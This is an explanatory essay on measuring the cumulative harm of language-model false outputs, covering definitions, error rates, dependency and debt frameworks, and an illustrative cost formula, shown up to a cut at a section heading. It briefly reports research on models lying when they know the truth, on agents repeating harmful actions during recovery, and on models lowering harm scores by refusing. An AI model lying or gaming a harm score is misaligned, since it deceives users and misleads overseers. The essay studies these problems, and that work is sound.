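# Measuring the cumulative harm of false outputs from language models

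## What an error rate leaves out

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and some of the text they produce is false. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, trace this to this method of prediction, since a likely sentence need not be true. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely, although every sentence in its training was true.

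Researchers and developers usually report false outputs as an error rate, the share of a model's answers in a test that are false. The rate is good for comparing two models on the same test. It doesn't measure the harm the errors cause, which depends on what people do with a false answer, how long it goes uncorrected and how much they base on it in the meantime. Cumulative harm is the total harm from a set of false outputs over a stated period, taking into account how long they went uncorrected and what people based on them.

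### False outputs, lies and "hallucinations"

A false output is a statement by a model that is untrue or unsupported, whether or not anything in the model represented it as such. For example, a claim in a summary is unsupported if the original document does not contain it. The claim may be true, but a reader who believes it came from the document is still wrong about what the document says.

That definition ignores the speaker's state of mind, which a definition of lying has to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional account of lying, which has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding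 in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional account, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. The account also implies that someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood has not lied.

Applying a definition of lying to a model requires a stand-in for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. A lie is then a statement that contradicts this "belief" and is intended to make the receiver accept it. The paper acknowledges that people still dispute whether models believe anything in the human sense. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly separates lying from error, reserving "lying" for cases where the model has the true answer available and an incentive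 to give another. Anyone trying to repair a model needs this distinction, since teaching a model more facts won't stop it from lying. The distinction is mostly unnecessary for adding up the harm, because a wrong dose makes a patient just as ill whether the model lied or was mistaken.

Most of the literature calls false outputs "hallucinations". The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there (*Large Language Models Hallucination*, 2025). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its changing meaning in computing. In machine translation research, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In research on summaries, it meant any passage that the source did not support. Later it came to mean fluent statements that are wrong about the world. For agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), it now also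 includes actions that don't fit the instructions or the situation.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a model that reads the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies factual questions might not, because it is correct. Liu and colleagues want the designers of every test to specify what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source to follow when two conflict.

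*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that only confident wrong answers should count as hallucinations. It treats "I don't know" and "I am not sure but maybe" as expressions of uncertainty, even though a test may mark both as incorrect. The paper bases this distinction on harm, because a hedge gives the reader a cue to check and a confident error does not. That seems a good reason to record the two separately. But a hedged wrong guess, unlike "I don't know", is still a false output, and a reader in a hurry can copy it without the hedge.

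*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) draws on misinformation research and defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause, with disinformation as the deliberate kind. Shao considers AI hallucinations a distinct form of misinformation because the system that produces them has no intent to deceive. The broad definition is more useful for measuring harm because it depends only on the content and the evidence.

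A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and a hallucination rate is the share of false answers on a benchmark. The rate depends on the denominator, which is all the questions in some benchmarks but could also be the questions the model attempted or the separate claims in its answers. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a single false claim makes the whole output a hallucination, so an answer with one false claim among forty counts the same as an answer with forty false claims.

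### The film date and the drug dose

Suppose a model answers a hundred questions and gets two wrong. One answer gives a film's release year as 1987 instead of 1986. The person who asked reads the date once and never thinks of it again. The other gives the daily dose of a drug as 50 milligrams instead of 5. A nurse copies it into a patient's record. The next doctor prescribes from the record, a pharmacist fills the prescription, and the hospital sends the dose in a discharge letter to the family doctor, who has no reason to doubt it.

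The error rate is 2 per cent, and the wrong dose and the wrong film date each account for half of it. Correcting either one lowers the rate to 1 per cent. A team that chooses repairs by their effect on the rate has no reason to prefer one to the other, and it will fix film dates if they are easier.

Medicine has long distinguished errors from the harm they cause. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention sorts medication errors by outcome into nine categories, A to I (NCC MERP, 2022). Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B covers errors that never reach the patient, and C covers errors that reach the patient but do no harm. Categories D to I cover, in order, extra monitoring, temporary harm, hospitalization, permanent harm, emergency measures to keep the patient alive, and death. The wrong dose in the example could fall into any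 category from B to I. It is a B if the pharmacist notices it, and it may be an I if nobody notices and the patient dies. In both cases the false output is the same and counts as one error in the error rate.

Even this index is not a cumulative measure. It grades what happened to a patient, but it does not account for the months the figure stayed in the record or the other documents that repeated it during that time.

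### The quantities a cumulative measure needs

Any estimate of total harm starts from the number of false outputs in daily use, which differs from the number on a benchmark. A benchmark asks the model each question once or a few times, while thousands of people may ask the same question in daily use. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that come and go with the wording of the prompt from persistent errors, which a model repeats however the question is phrased. The two kinds can look identical on existing benchmarks, but their effects would differ in a hospital, where a model with a persistent error about a dose would give the same wrong answer to every nurse who asked.

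Severity is how bad the consequence is for one person or task that relies on the false output. It depends as much on how the output is used as on what it says. A wrong release date for a film does almost no harm if someone uses it to settle an argument in a pub, but more if a lawyer uses it to work out when a copyright expires.

Reliance is the probability that a person or system that receives the false output acts on it. It can rise as the error rate falls. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model which is right 99 per cent of the time may be a greater hazard than one which is right half the time, because people would come to rely on the better model and be harmed when it fails. They present this as an argument, not a finding. If they are even partly right, a lower error rate does not guarantee less harm.

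Duration is the time from when someone first relies on a false output until someone corrects it. It starts at first reliance because a wrong dose that nobody has read has not yet caused harm. The correction rate is the probability, per unit of time, that someone corrects a false output that is still uncorrected. This rate is high and durations are short where pharmacists review every record weekly, but the rate is close to zero in an archive that nobody opens. Residual harm is harm that continues after the correction, as when a hospital corrects a patient's record but the patient's kidneys do not recover.

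A dependent is a decision, document, piece of code, belief or later model output that rests on the false output. The nurse's entry in the record, the prescription and the discharge letter are all dependents of the wrong dose. A dependency graph is a diagram with arrows running from each claim to whatever somebody built on it. Propagation is the passing of an error along those arrows, from one step, agent or document to a later one. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer linked business questions, labels a wrong answer as independent of the others, as a root that causes later errors, or as inherited from an earlier answer. These labels matter when counting harm because correcting a root error doesn't automatically correct its dependents. After someone fixes the patient's record, the family doctor may still prescribe from the uncorrected discharge letter.

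An error can grow or shrink as it passes along a chain. The amplification factor is the error score at the end of the chain divided by the score at its start, so a value below one means the chain reduced the error. For example, a pharmacist can reduce an error by phoning the ward about a dose ten times the usual one.

Finally, an error rate leaves out the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the false output. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm, under which an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. In the case of the wrong dose, the model might instead have given the right figure. Without the model, the nurse might have looked the dose up in a reference book or, without a book, relied on memory, which is also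 sometimes wrong. The same wrong dose counts as less harmful when compared with the nurse's memory than with a correct answer.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action that fits the question, such as a placebo for a medicine or standard clinical practice for a negligent decision. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reviews many rival definitions, some based on causes and others on comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, and adds its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raises a practical difficulty in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. The document calls for baseline metrics wherever AI is to assist or replace human work, but says these are hard to systematize because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

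The baseline also raises the question of whether benefits may cancel harms. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, yet doctors prefer the first treatment, because the second kills some patients (a tenth of all those treated) who would have recovered on their own. Similarly, a model that answers drug questions better on average than a tired nurse may still hurt some patients whom the nurse would not have hurt, and a net figure would hide them. Researchers who measure cumulative harm therefore have to state whether their figure is net or gross, and the gross figure seems the safer one to publish first.

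### Harm, risk and who pays

If a chatbot gives a wrong dose but nobody has read it, the error has caused no harm, though it might. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed terms to distinguish actual from potential harm in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that an AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard is one in which the harm is only potential. Risk, which NIST defines as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, belongs with hazards.

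An error rate can help estimate risk by roughly indicating how often harm could begin, but it doesn't measure how large that harm would be, so it is not itself a measure of risk or harm. It also comes from a test, and NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Cumulative harm can mean a record of past losses or a forecast of future ones. Both are legitimate, but adding them together would mix actual losses with losses that may never happen.

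A false output often harms someone other than the person who asked for it. NIST notes that the people a system harms are not always its direct users. The drug example is an ordinary case, since the nurse is the user and the patient takes the tablets. Two of the real cases that Shao collects also involve harm to someone other than the user. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations, where the patient has the most to lose. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline faced legal consequences. The pharmacist who catches the wrong dose also loses time. Surveying only users about their losses would miss a good part of the total.

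### Who would use such a measure

Developers would use a measure of cumulative harm to choose what to fix. Of the two errors in the example, they would fix the dose error first. The measure might also show that correcting errors faster prevents more harm than slightly improving the model. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in a product or a hospital, would use the measure to decide where a person must check the output before anyone acts on it. They may well get a different figure from the developer's for the same model. NIST observes that developers and deployers can see risk differently and that their metrics may not align.

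An insurer would need to know the expected cost of claims and whether many errors are likely to occur together, because a persistent error in a widely used model could affect many policyholders in the same month. Regulators need to know which harms are frequent or serious enough to justify a rule. The OECD's common definitions are meant to help by letting governments compare incidents across borders. The OECD lists severity, scale, reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm worth recording.

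As of October 2026, there appears to be no accepted measure that weights false outputs by how long they last and how much depends on them. NIST lists the lack of consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk as an open problem. Some existing work covers parts of such a measure. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) sorts invented entries in prescriptions into tiers of severity, and *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades errors on a finer scale. The harm model in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) includes belief, scale, severity, duration and cumulative effect, but it produces a judgement about each claim rather than a running total.

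## Measures that have been proposed

Most proposals for measuring more than an error rate date from 2025 and 2026. Some estimate how often people are harmed, or how bad a model's worst answers are. Others try to measure how much depends on a false claim, and a large group uses the idea of debt from software engineering. Few of the proposals have been tested on data, and most of those tests measured something other than cumulative harm.

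### Harm per patient visit

Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose a measure for hospitals and clinics. P(harm) is the probability that a patient's visit involving AI leads to an adverse outcome, of at least a chosen severity, within a chosen time. The name plays on P(doom), a shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. P(harm) concerns a duller danger, in which many small shifts in diagnosis, triage, training or workflow add up without any single disaster. In symbols:

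P(harm) = P(outcome of severity s or worse within time h | workflow w, model version v, patient mix x)

P(harm | workflow, model version, severity, time limit) is the probability of harm given those four conditions. A hospital fixes these conditions before it looks at any results. Independent reviewers then examine the visits, and statisticians adjust for how ill the patients were and how the clinic works. The estimate can be an adjusted share of visits that involved harm, with a confidence interval, or it can come from a statistical model that pools several sites. Each estimate applies to one workflow and one model version, so P(harm) is a set of numbers, with a separate one for each combination.

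Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker warn that without a valid comparison group, P(harm) is not the share of harm that AI caused. Suppose a hospital reviews 2,000 visits involving a triage tool and finds that 30 patients needed intensive care within a month, so P(harm) is 1.5 per cent. If 28 patients would have needed intensive care anyway, the tool added only two cases.

They want hospitals to watch for disagreement between AI and clinicians over complex patients, automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion), skills that decay or never form, and consumer tools that send people to the wrong level of care. They also raise a less developed concern that one faulty model could fail in many hospitals at once. They treat all of these as hypotheses because the evidence so far is early and often comes from written case descriptions or old records. Their abstract describes pilot use as a future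 step and reports no results.

The measure would catch some of the harm from a wrong drug dose but miss much of the later harm. It counts only outcomes within a set time after the visit, however long the wrong dose stays in the record. A family doctor might prescribe from the discharge letter six months later without using an AI tool, and that appointment wouldn't count as an AI-exposed visit.

### What "cumulative" means in SHARP

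*SHARP* (Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles) includes a quantity called "cumulative log-risk", which is not a running total of harm despite its name. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models and had three language-model judges, two of which were also among the eleven, rate every response. The ratings produce four scores between 0 and 1, for bias (b), fairness (f), ethics (e) and epistemic reliability (k), with higher scores meaning more harm. False statements fall mainly under epistemic reliability.

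SHARP combines the four scores with a formula from reliability engineering. Imagine a machine with four parts that breaks down if any one of them fails. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all four survive is the product of their separate chances of surviving, and the chance of a breakdown is whatever remains:

H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

Engineers call this a union of failures. The trouble with H is that it bunches up near 1 when the scores are high. In the worst 5 per cent of prompts, ten of the eleven models averaged between 0.96 and 1.00, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Taking logarithms spreads them out. Moving the 1 across gives 1 − H = (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k), and since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

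L = −log(1 − H) = −log(1 − b) − log(1 − f) − log(1 − e) − log(1 − k)

L is the cumulative log-risk. For example, a response that scores 0.1 on bias, fairness and ethics and 0.5 on epistemic reliability has H = 0.64. Its log-risk is 0.105 three times over plus 0.693, or about 1.01, so one can see at once that unreliability contributes most of it. (SHARP also adds a millionth inside each logarithm to avoid infinities, which makes the equality approximate.)

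The sum covers four dimensions of a single response and doesn't add up harm across weeks, readers or documents. The scores also aren't real probabilities. Abhishek and colleagues describe L as a score for ranking and the independence assumption as a rough convenience. A false statement about an ethnic group, for example, could plausibly raise both the bias score and the reliability score.

For each model, SHARP then reports CVaR95, the average of L over the worst 5 per cent of prompts, here about 45 of them. Insurers and banks use the same statistic for rare large losses. It suits false outputs well because one fatal dosing error matters more than many wrong film dates. However, the results support its use less strongly than the abstract suggests. The published averages and tail scores include no pair of models that fits the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ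 more than twofold in the tail. Any two models whose tail scores differ twofold also differ at least 2.8-fold in their averages. Ranking the models by tail score instead of average swaps only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both.

False and unreliable statements make up only 18 to 33 per cent of the tail score, depending on the model, and the judges disagreed about them more than about anything else. Abhishek and colleagues stress that they tested only single replies, that a model can lower its score by refusing to answer, and that they did not model the effects on later decisions.

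### Scoring an error by its connections

A more abstract proposal measures how far an answer is from the truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hallucination cost" by comparing the set of facts in a response with the set in a provably correct answer. It is the size of everything that appears in only one of the sets, so omissions count as well as inventions. The definition doesn't account for who reads the answer or what happens as a result, so a wrong film date and a wrong dose count equally unless whoever applies the formula gives doses more weight.

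Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, do give some errors more weight than others. Their framework, Schema, tests agents on biomedical questions and checks the factual claims in each step of their reasoning. A claim receives a penalty of 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if nobody can verify it and 1 if the evidence refutes it. Schema then weights each claim by how well connected its subject is:

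weight = 1 + log(1 + d)

Here d is the number of links a concept has in a map of biomedical concepts, which software builds from existing test questions and the research literature. A claim about something outside the map has a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, a concept with 10 links has a weight of 3.4 and one with 1,000 links has a weight of 7.9, so heavily connected concepts count for more without dominating the measure.

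The weighting changed how some models compared when Feng and colleagues tested ten of them on 1,295 questions. On the 800 questions about proteins, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.1-Fast had almost the same unweighted severity, 0.179 and 0.187. With the weights, they scored 0.268 and 0.352. Grok's score rose more because its errors fell more often on concepts that many other concepts connect to.

This is the closest thing to a tested measure that accounts for dependence, but it counts links between concepts, not things people have built on a claim. It therefore gives a high weight to an error about a famous enzyme in a note that nobody reads, and a low weight to a wrong dose of an obscure drug that five documents have repeated. "Severity" here means how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, not how much harm the claim does to people.

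Feng and colleagues also tried to find out what would have happened without the false claims. They took 141 failed attempts by one model, replaced false claims with corrections, kept everything before the edit unchanged, and let the agent continue. In 65 cases (46 per cent) it reached the right answer. Corrections worked less often when the agent had started from a wrong fact (13 of 36) than when it had the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer (33 of 68). Most proposals lack a counterfactual baseline like this one, but the agent's later steps still involve chance, and some of the 65 might have succeeded on a second attempt without the corrections.

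*MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models, includes a hallucination persistence ratio, which is the share of false claims that reappear in later turns of a conversation. If a model introduces ten false claims and four reappear, the ratio is 0.4. A claim that reappears once counts as much as one that reappears in every turn. The ratio also doesn't measure how long claims persist, because ten turns may take two minutes or two weeks. Related ratios in the benchmark measure whether false content reaches the final decision and what happens when something explicitly contradicts it.

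### Debts and the people who pay them

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan. A team that writes code quickly can release its product sooner, but it will have to rewrite the code later, which is like repaying the principal. Until then, all work on that code takes longer, which is like paying interest. Programmers call this technical debt.

*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, treats unchecked AI-generated work as a form of debt. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to correct work that people produced with AI faster than they checked it. The debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, and often a separate "burden bearer". If a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases, the lawyer is the debtor and the judge who has to look them up is the burden bearer. The preprint's other examples of burden bearers include teachers,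 reviewers, clients and administrative staff. It recommends registers of outstanding debt and automatic tests of citations. The framework is conceptual, and the abstract gives no formula for the interest rate or unit for the principal.

*Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) traces the distinction between those who incur a debt and those who bear it to Petrozzino's idea of "ethical debt", which developers incur and marginalized communities bear. The paper also cites Ladson-Billings's argument that yearly gaps in school achievement are snapshots of a cumulative "education debt". Much like those yearly gaps, an error rate is a snapshot that doesn't show how harm accumulates.

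A debt of this kind measures the work needed to correct errors, not the harm they have already done. If a wrong dose has spread through a patient's records, correcting them might take a pharmacist an hour. The debt includes that hour but not the damage to the patient's kidneys, which correcting the records cannot undo. A hospital could therefore clear its AI debt every week and still harm patients just as often.

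Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu's *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) presents the most detailed model in this family. Agentic technical debt is the liability that builds up when a team takes shortcuts in designing or governing an AI agent, such as leaving tools undocumented or letting the agent's memory go stale. Stochastic tax is the recurring cost of keeping an agent within acceptable bounds when it may behave differently each time it does the same task. The debt is a stock, like a loan balance, while the tax is a flow that continues at a lower rate even after the debt is paid off.

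The model scores debt (D) from 0 to 1. Each month's score is last month's plus new debt minus whatever the team has repaired. The tax has eight parts: testing, monitoring, retries and repairs, referrals to people, retesting after changes, delay, computing, and security. Each part follows the same formula:

cost = (F + V × N) × (1 + β × D) × Ψ

F is a fixed cost, V is a cost per transaction and N is the number of transactions. The coefficient β sets how strongly debt raises that particular cost. At β = 2.5, the value that Hydari and colleagues use for retries, raising debt from zero to its maximum multiplies the cost by 3.5. With no debt, the middle factor equals 1, so the tax stays above zero. The last factor, Ψ, adjusts for how widely people use the agent, how many tools it has, how long its chains of steps are, how freely it can act and how variable the model is.

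Hydari and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month. The tax is 69 cents per invoice with no debt, 75 cents at a debt of 0.1 and 1.08 dollars at 0.6. They then compare a careless team with a careful one over a year. In the twelfth month, the careless team pays about 3,804 dollars more. They convert this to roughly 45,600 dollars a year, which assumes the gap is that large in every month. A cumulative measure would instead add up the monthly gaps in their simulation, which start small and total about 28,000 dollars.

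The numbers in the simulation are illustrative, and none comes from a real company. Hydari and colleagues suggest estimating β by comparing periods that have different debt scores but are otherwise similar. They advise treating the results as scenarios until a team has made this estimate.

The bigger problem for measuring harm is that the tax covers the cost of controlling errors and leaves out most losses from the errors that get through. A company that stopped referring doubtful invoices to its staff would lower its tax while paying more false invoices. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which prices models by the cost of obtaining a correct answer, also leaves out losses from mistakes that an expert fails to catch, mentioning them only as a possible extension.

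### Whether the debt grows by itself

*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) uses the term "contagious debt" for shortcuts that take more work to fix as other people build on them. Its example is a shortcut in an interface, the part of a program that other programs connect to. Every new component that relies on the interface is one more thing to change when someone repairs it. A false figure in a hospital's standard dosing table would create the same problem, since each record copied from the table would also need to be corrected.

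The paper's main subject is whether a young company should take shortcuts at all. It treats a shortcut as an option, a financial contract that one may use or let lapse: the company pays for the repair only if its product succeeds. In one illustrative calculation, when the company gives its product a 30 per cent chance of being what customers want, a promise to spend a dollar on repairs later costs it about 23 cents. But this reasoning fails for what Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call toxic debt, which costs money for as long as it exists, whether or not the company survives. They write the expected loss per period as:

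ℓ = λ × L

Here λ is the chance of a damaging event in each period and L is the loss if it happens. A security hole with a 1 per cent monthly chance of causing a loss of 50,000 dollars costs 500 dollars a month on average until someone closes it. A wrong dose in a patient's record is also toxic in this sense, and under the formula its expected loss grows with time.

Contagious debt supplies a term for dependents and toxic debt a term for duration, but the two remain separate ideas. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari say that contagion is an informal extension, because each shortcut in their model adds a fixed amount of debt. Their paper contains no empirical results. Its most usable suggestion may be to review a shortcut as soon as something outside the original project starts to depend on it.

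In the glossary entry *What is AI Hallucination Debt?*, consultant Richard Ewing uses "hallucination debt" for the accumulated risk from AI-generated falsehoods that an organisation accepts as true and passes on through its decisions, systems and messages to customers. He claims that this debt grows exponentially because every system that takes in false data becomes a new source of it.

The entry gives no data or formula for this. It gives an unsourced range of 2 to 15 per cent for hallucination rates and several figures on computing costs that are unrelated to how errors spread. Its advice on measurement is to track accuracy, monitor later decisions and look for errors that have spread, which is sensible but doesn't produce a number. It also promotes a product. Much of the page looks like a template with the term inserted. A comparison table lists the advantages of hallucination debt over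 human workers, and one of the top levels of a "maturity model" describes hallucination debt as "a competitive moat".

False documents can multiply exponentially only if each one leads, on average, to more than one further false document before somebody corrects it, a condition missing from the entry. If each leads to an average of only half a document, the expected number of later false documents is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to one, and the spread dies out. Experiments that pass errors from one agent to another can help show where each case applies.

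### Counting what nobody has checked

Verification debt comes closest to covering everything a cumulative measure needs. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term for the checking that researchers still have to do before they can rely on an AI-generated claim, method or result. An unchecked idea in a notebook becomes a debt only when somebody designs an experiment around it or uses it to support another claim. This fits well with counting duration from the time somebody first relies on an output.

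Celik and Al-Hashimi propose tracking the debt with a map of the research project, which is effectively a dependency graph. Arrows connect questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and the map records who or what produced each one and when somebody checked it. If a test later refutes an assumption, the researchers can follow the arrows to everything that needs rechecking. Before important decisions, a named person must either clear the outstanding checks or openly accept the risk.

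Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest five indicators of the debt: how many unchecked items there are, how old they are, how consequential they are, how many layers of other work depend on them, and how long they take to resolve. They do not present these as a direct measurement, and nobody has yet tested them or combined them into a formula. A difficulty is how to weigh one old, trivial claim against ten recent, serious ones.

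Verification debt also counts both true and false claims. Celik and Al-Hashimi mention that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, at various stages of checking, and later revised or withdrew some of them. A large share may turn out to be correct, but the backlog would still be a large verification debt, so the figure measures exposure to error more than harm. It can also be too low, because a careless check removes an item from the count and leaves the mistake in place.

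Two other proposed debts are narrower. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "calibration debt", a growing mismatch between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. The concept is useful for thinking about reliance, which most of the other proposals leave out. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) concerns software whose maintainers can no longer explain what it does. The size of this debt is the share of the software's behaviour that none of them understands, and the consequences appear when something breaks. It would matter mainly for correction, because people take longer to repair what they don't understand.

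### A social cost of false outputs

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats false outputs as an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. AI companies earn money from their models, while users pay to check outputs before using them and to correct decisions based on false ones. A full estimate must include both costs. If a hospital hires two more pharmacists to check doses, fewer patients may be injured, but some of the cost has moved to the wage bill.

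Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model the market for news and treat untruthful content as a "public bad", the reverse of a public good such as clean air. In their model, AI changes how cheaply producers can make misinformation and how well readers can recognize it. The model covers the entire market and doesn't estimate the harm from a single false answer.

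The obvious precedent is the social cost of carbon, which estimates all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It is a cumulative measure because the gas stays in the air and keeps doing damage for many years. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for false outputs. Such a figure would be harder to use because tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted at the same time all do the same damage, while a false film date and a false drug dose can do very different amounts of harm.

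### The proposals compared

In the table, "partly" means a proposal includes something related to the quantity, such as conversation turns instead of time. The correction column covers either the speed or the cost of correcting an error.

| Proposal | Severity | Reliance | Duration | Dependents | Correction | Tried on data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(harm) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No pilot reported |
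| SHARP | Yes, as rated by AI judges | No | No | No | No | 11 models, 901 prompts |
| Hallucination cost | No | No | No | No | No | No, a mathematical definition |
| Schema's weighted severity | No | No | No | Partly, links between concepts | No | 10 models, 1,295 questions |
| *MedBench v5* ratios | No | No | Partly, in turns | Partly, later turns and final decisions | Partly, response to contradiction | A benchmark for clinical models |
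| AI debt | No | No | Partly, as interest | No | Yes, as a cost | No, conceptual |
| Agentic technical debt and stochastic tax | No | No | Partly, debt carries over each month | Partly, length of the chain | Yes, as a cost | Invented example only |
| Contagious and toxic debt | Yes, as a loss | No | Yes, for toxic debt | Yes, but informally | Yes, as a cost | No |
| Hallucination debt | No | No | No | Asserted, with no formula | No | No |
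| Calibration debt | No | Yes | No | No | No | No, conceptual |
| Verification debt | Yes | Partly, only claims already in use | Yes, as age | Yes, as depth | Yes, as time to resolve | No |

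## How a measure weighted by time and dependence would be computed

Nobody appears to have published a formula that weights false outputs by both how long they last and how much depends on them, so the one below is only an illustration. *HARP* (2026), which studies attacks on groups of AI agents, comes fairly close to measuring dependence. It adds up the harm scores of every agent in a run and compares the total with the scores of the attacked agents alone. This comparison shows how far the harm spread during the run, but it has no term for time.

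### Adding up the cost of one false output

Suppose a model's output gives a courier's charge as 4 dollars a parcel when the real charge is 5. A shop employee copies the figure into two price lists, and each list then costs the shop 10 dollars a day. Five days later, somebody copies it into a third list, which also costs the shop 10 dollars a day. Seven days after that, the bookkeeper notices the mistake and corrects all three lists.

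Two lists for five days and three lists for seven days make 31 "dependent-days", which cost 310 dollars. The bookkeeper's time costs 40 dollars, and the shop loses another 75 by honouring quotes it has already sent out. The total is 425 dollars. In symbols:

H = c × ∫ D(t) dt + R + S

Here c is the cost per dependent per day, D(t) is the number of live dependents on day t, R is the cost of the repair and S is the residual harm. A dependent is live while it is still wrong and still in use. The integral adds up D(t) over every day of the error's duration. For a set of false outputs, the total is the sum of each output's H.

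Severity and the counterfactual baseline both enter the formula through c, which should include only losses that the shop would have avoided without the model's answer. Reliance affects the number of dependents. If 20 people receive the false figure and each has a 10 per cent chance of using it, the expected number of dependents is two.

A steady daily cost fits an error in a price list better than a wrong drug dose, which may do nothing for weeks and then put a patient in hospital. The formula still works if c is the average daily cost. If a wrong dose has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing an injury that costs 40,000 dollars, c is 40 dollars.

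Residual harm may be more than a minor part of the total. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined AI agents that continued a task after one of their actions was only partly completed. Some then did damage, most often by repeating something they had already done. The damage remained in 49 of the 51 cases in which an agent took a harmful action. These were actions, not false statements, but they suggest that an agent that recovers and continues its task often leaves the damage it caused unrepaired.

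### When dependents multiply

The shop could count its dependents afterwards, but a forecast needs assumptions about how they grow and when somebody corrects the error. The simplest assumption is steady growth at a rate g, so that an error with D0 dependents at the start has D0 × e^(gt) after t days. A positive g describes what Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call contagious debt. If the correction rate is a constant m, the probability that the error is still uncorrected after t days is e^(−mt), and errors last 1/m days on average. The expected cost on day t is then:

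c × D0 × e^(gt) × e^(−mt) = c × D0 × e^(−(m − g)t)

When m is greater than g, this amount shrinks every day, and adding it up over all future days gives:

expected total = c × D0 / (m − g)

Repair costs and residual harm are added to this amount. If m equals g, each future day adds the same amount, c × D0, so the total grows without limit unless the calculation has an end date. If g is greater than m, each day adds more than the day before.

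Take c = 10 dollars a day, D0 = 2 and m = 0.10 a day, so that the average error lasts ten days:

| Growth rate g, per day | Expected total (dollars) | Cost of the median error (dollars) | Share of the expected total that arises after day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 139 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 166 | 22% |
| 0.09 | 2,000 | 192 | 74% |

The distribution of error durations is the same in all three rows. Half of the errors are gone within a week, and only 5 per cent last past day 30. In the bottom row, those few errors accumulate so many dependents that they account for most of the cost. An auditor who examined a few dozen errors would probably miss the most expensive ones and report an average cost that was far too low. Putting the average duration of ten days into the formula also gives too low a figure, only 324 dollars.

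When g is close to m, a small improvement in correction greatly reduces the expected total. Raising m from 0.10 to 0.11 in the bottom row halves that total to 1,000 dollars, which saves the shop as much as halving the number of false outputs would. With no growth, the same improvement saves only 18 dollars per error.

At g = 0.12, the expected total after one year is about 1.5 million dollars, which is implausibly high for a shop with a wrong courier charge. No real error keeps gaining dependents forever. If the shop has at most 50 price lists, the expected total cannot exceed c × 50 / m, or 5,000 dollars, however fast the error spreads. When the computed total is infinite, any finite figure depends on the cap or the time limit, so anyone who publishes a total has to state which one they used.

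The constant m is a guess too. More dependents mean more people who might notice the error, but repetition can also make a false figure look established. Records of how long real errors lasted can help estimate it.

### Following an error through a graph

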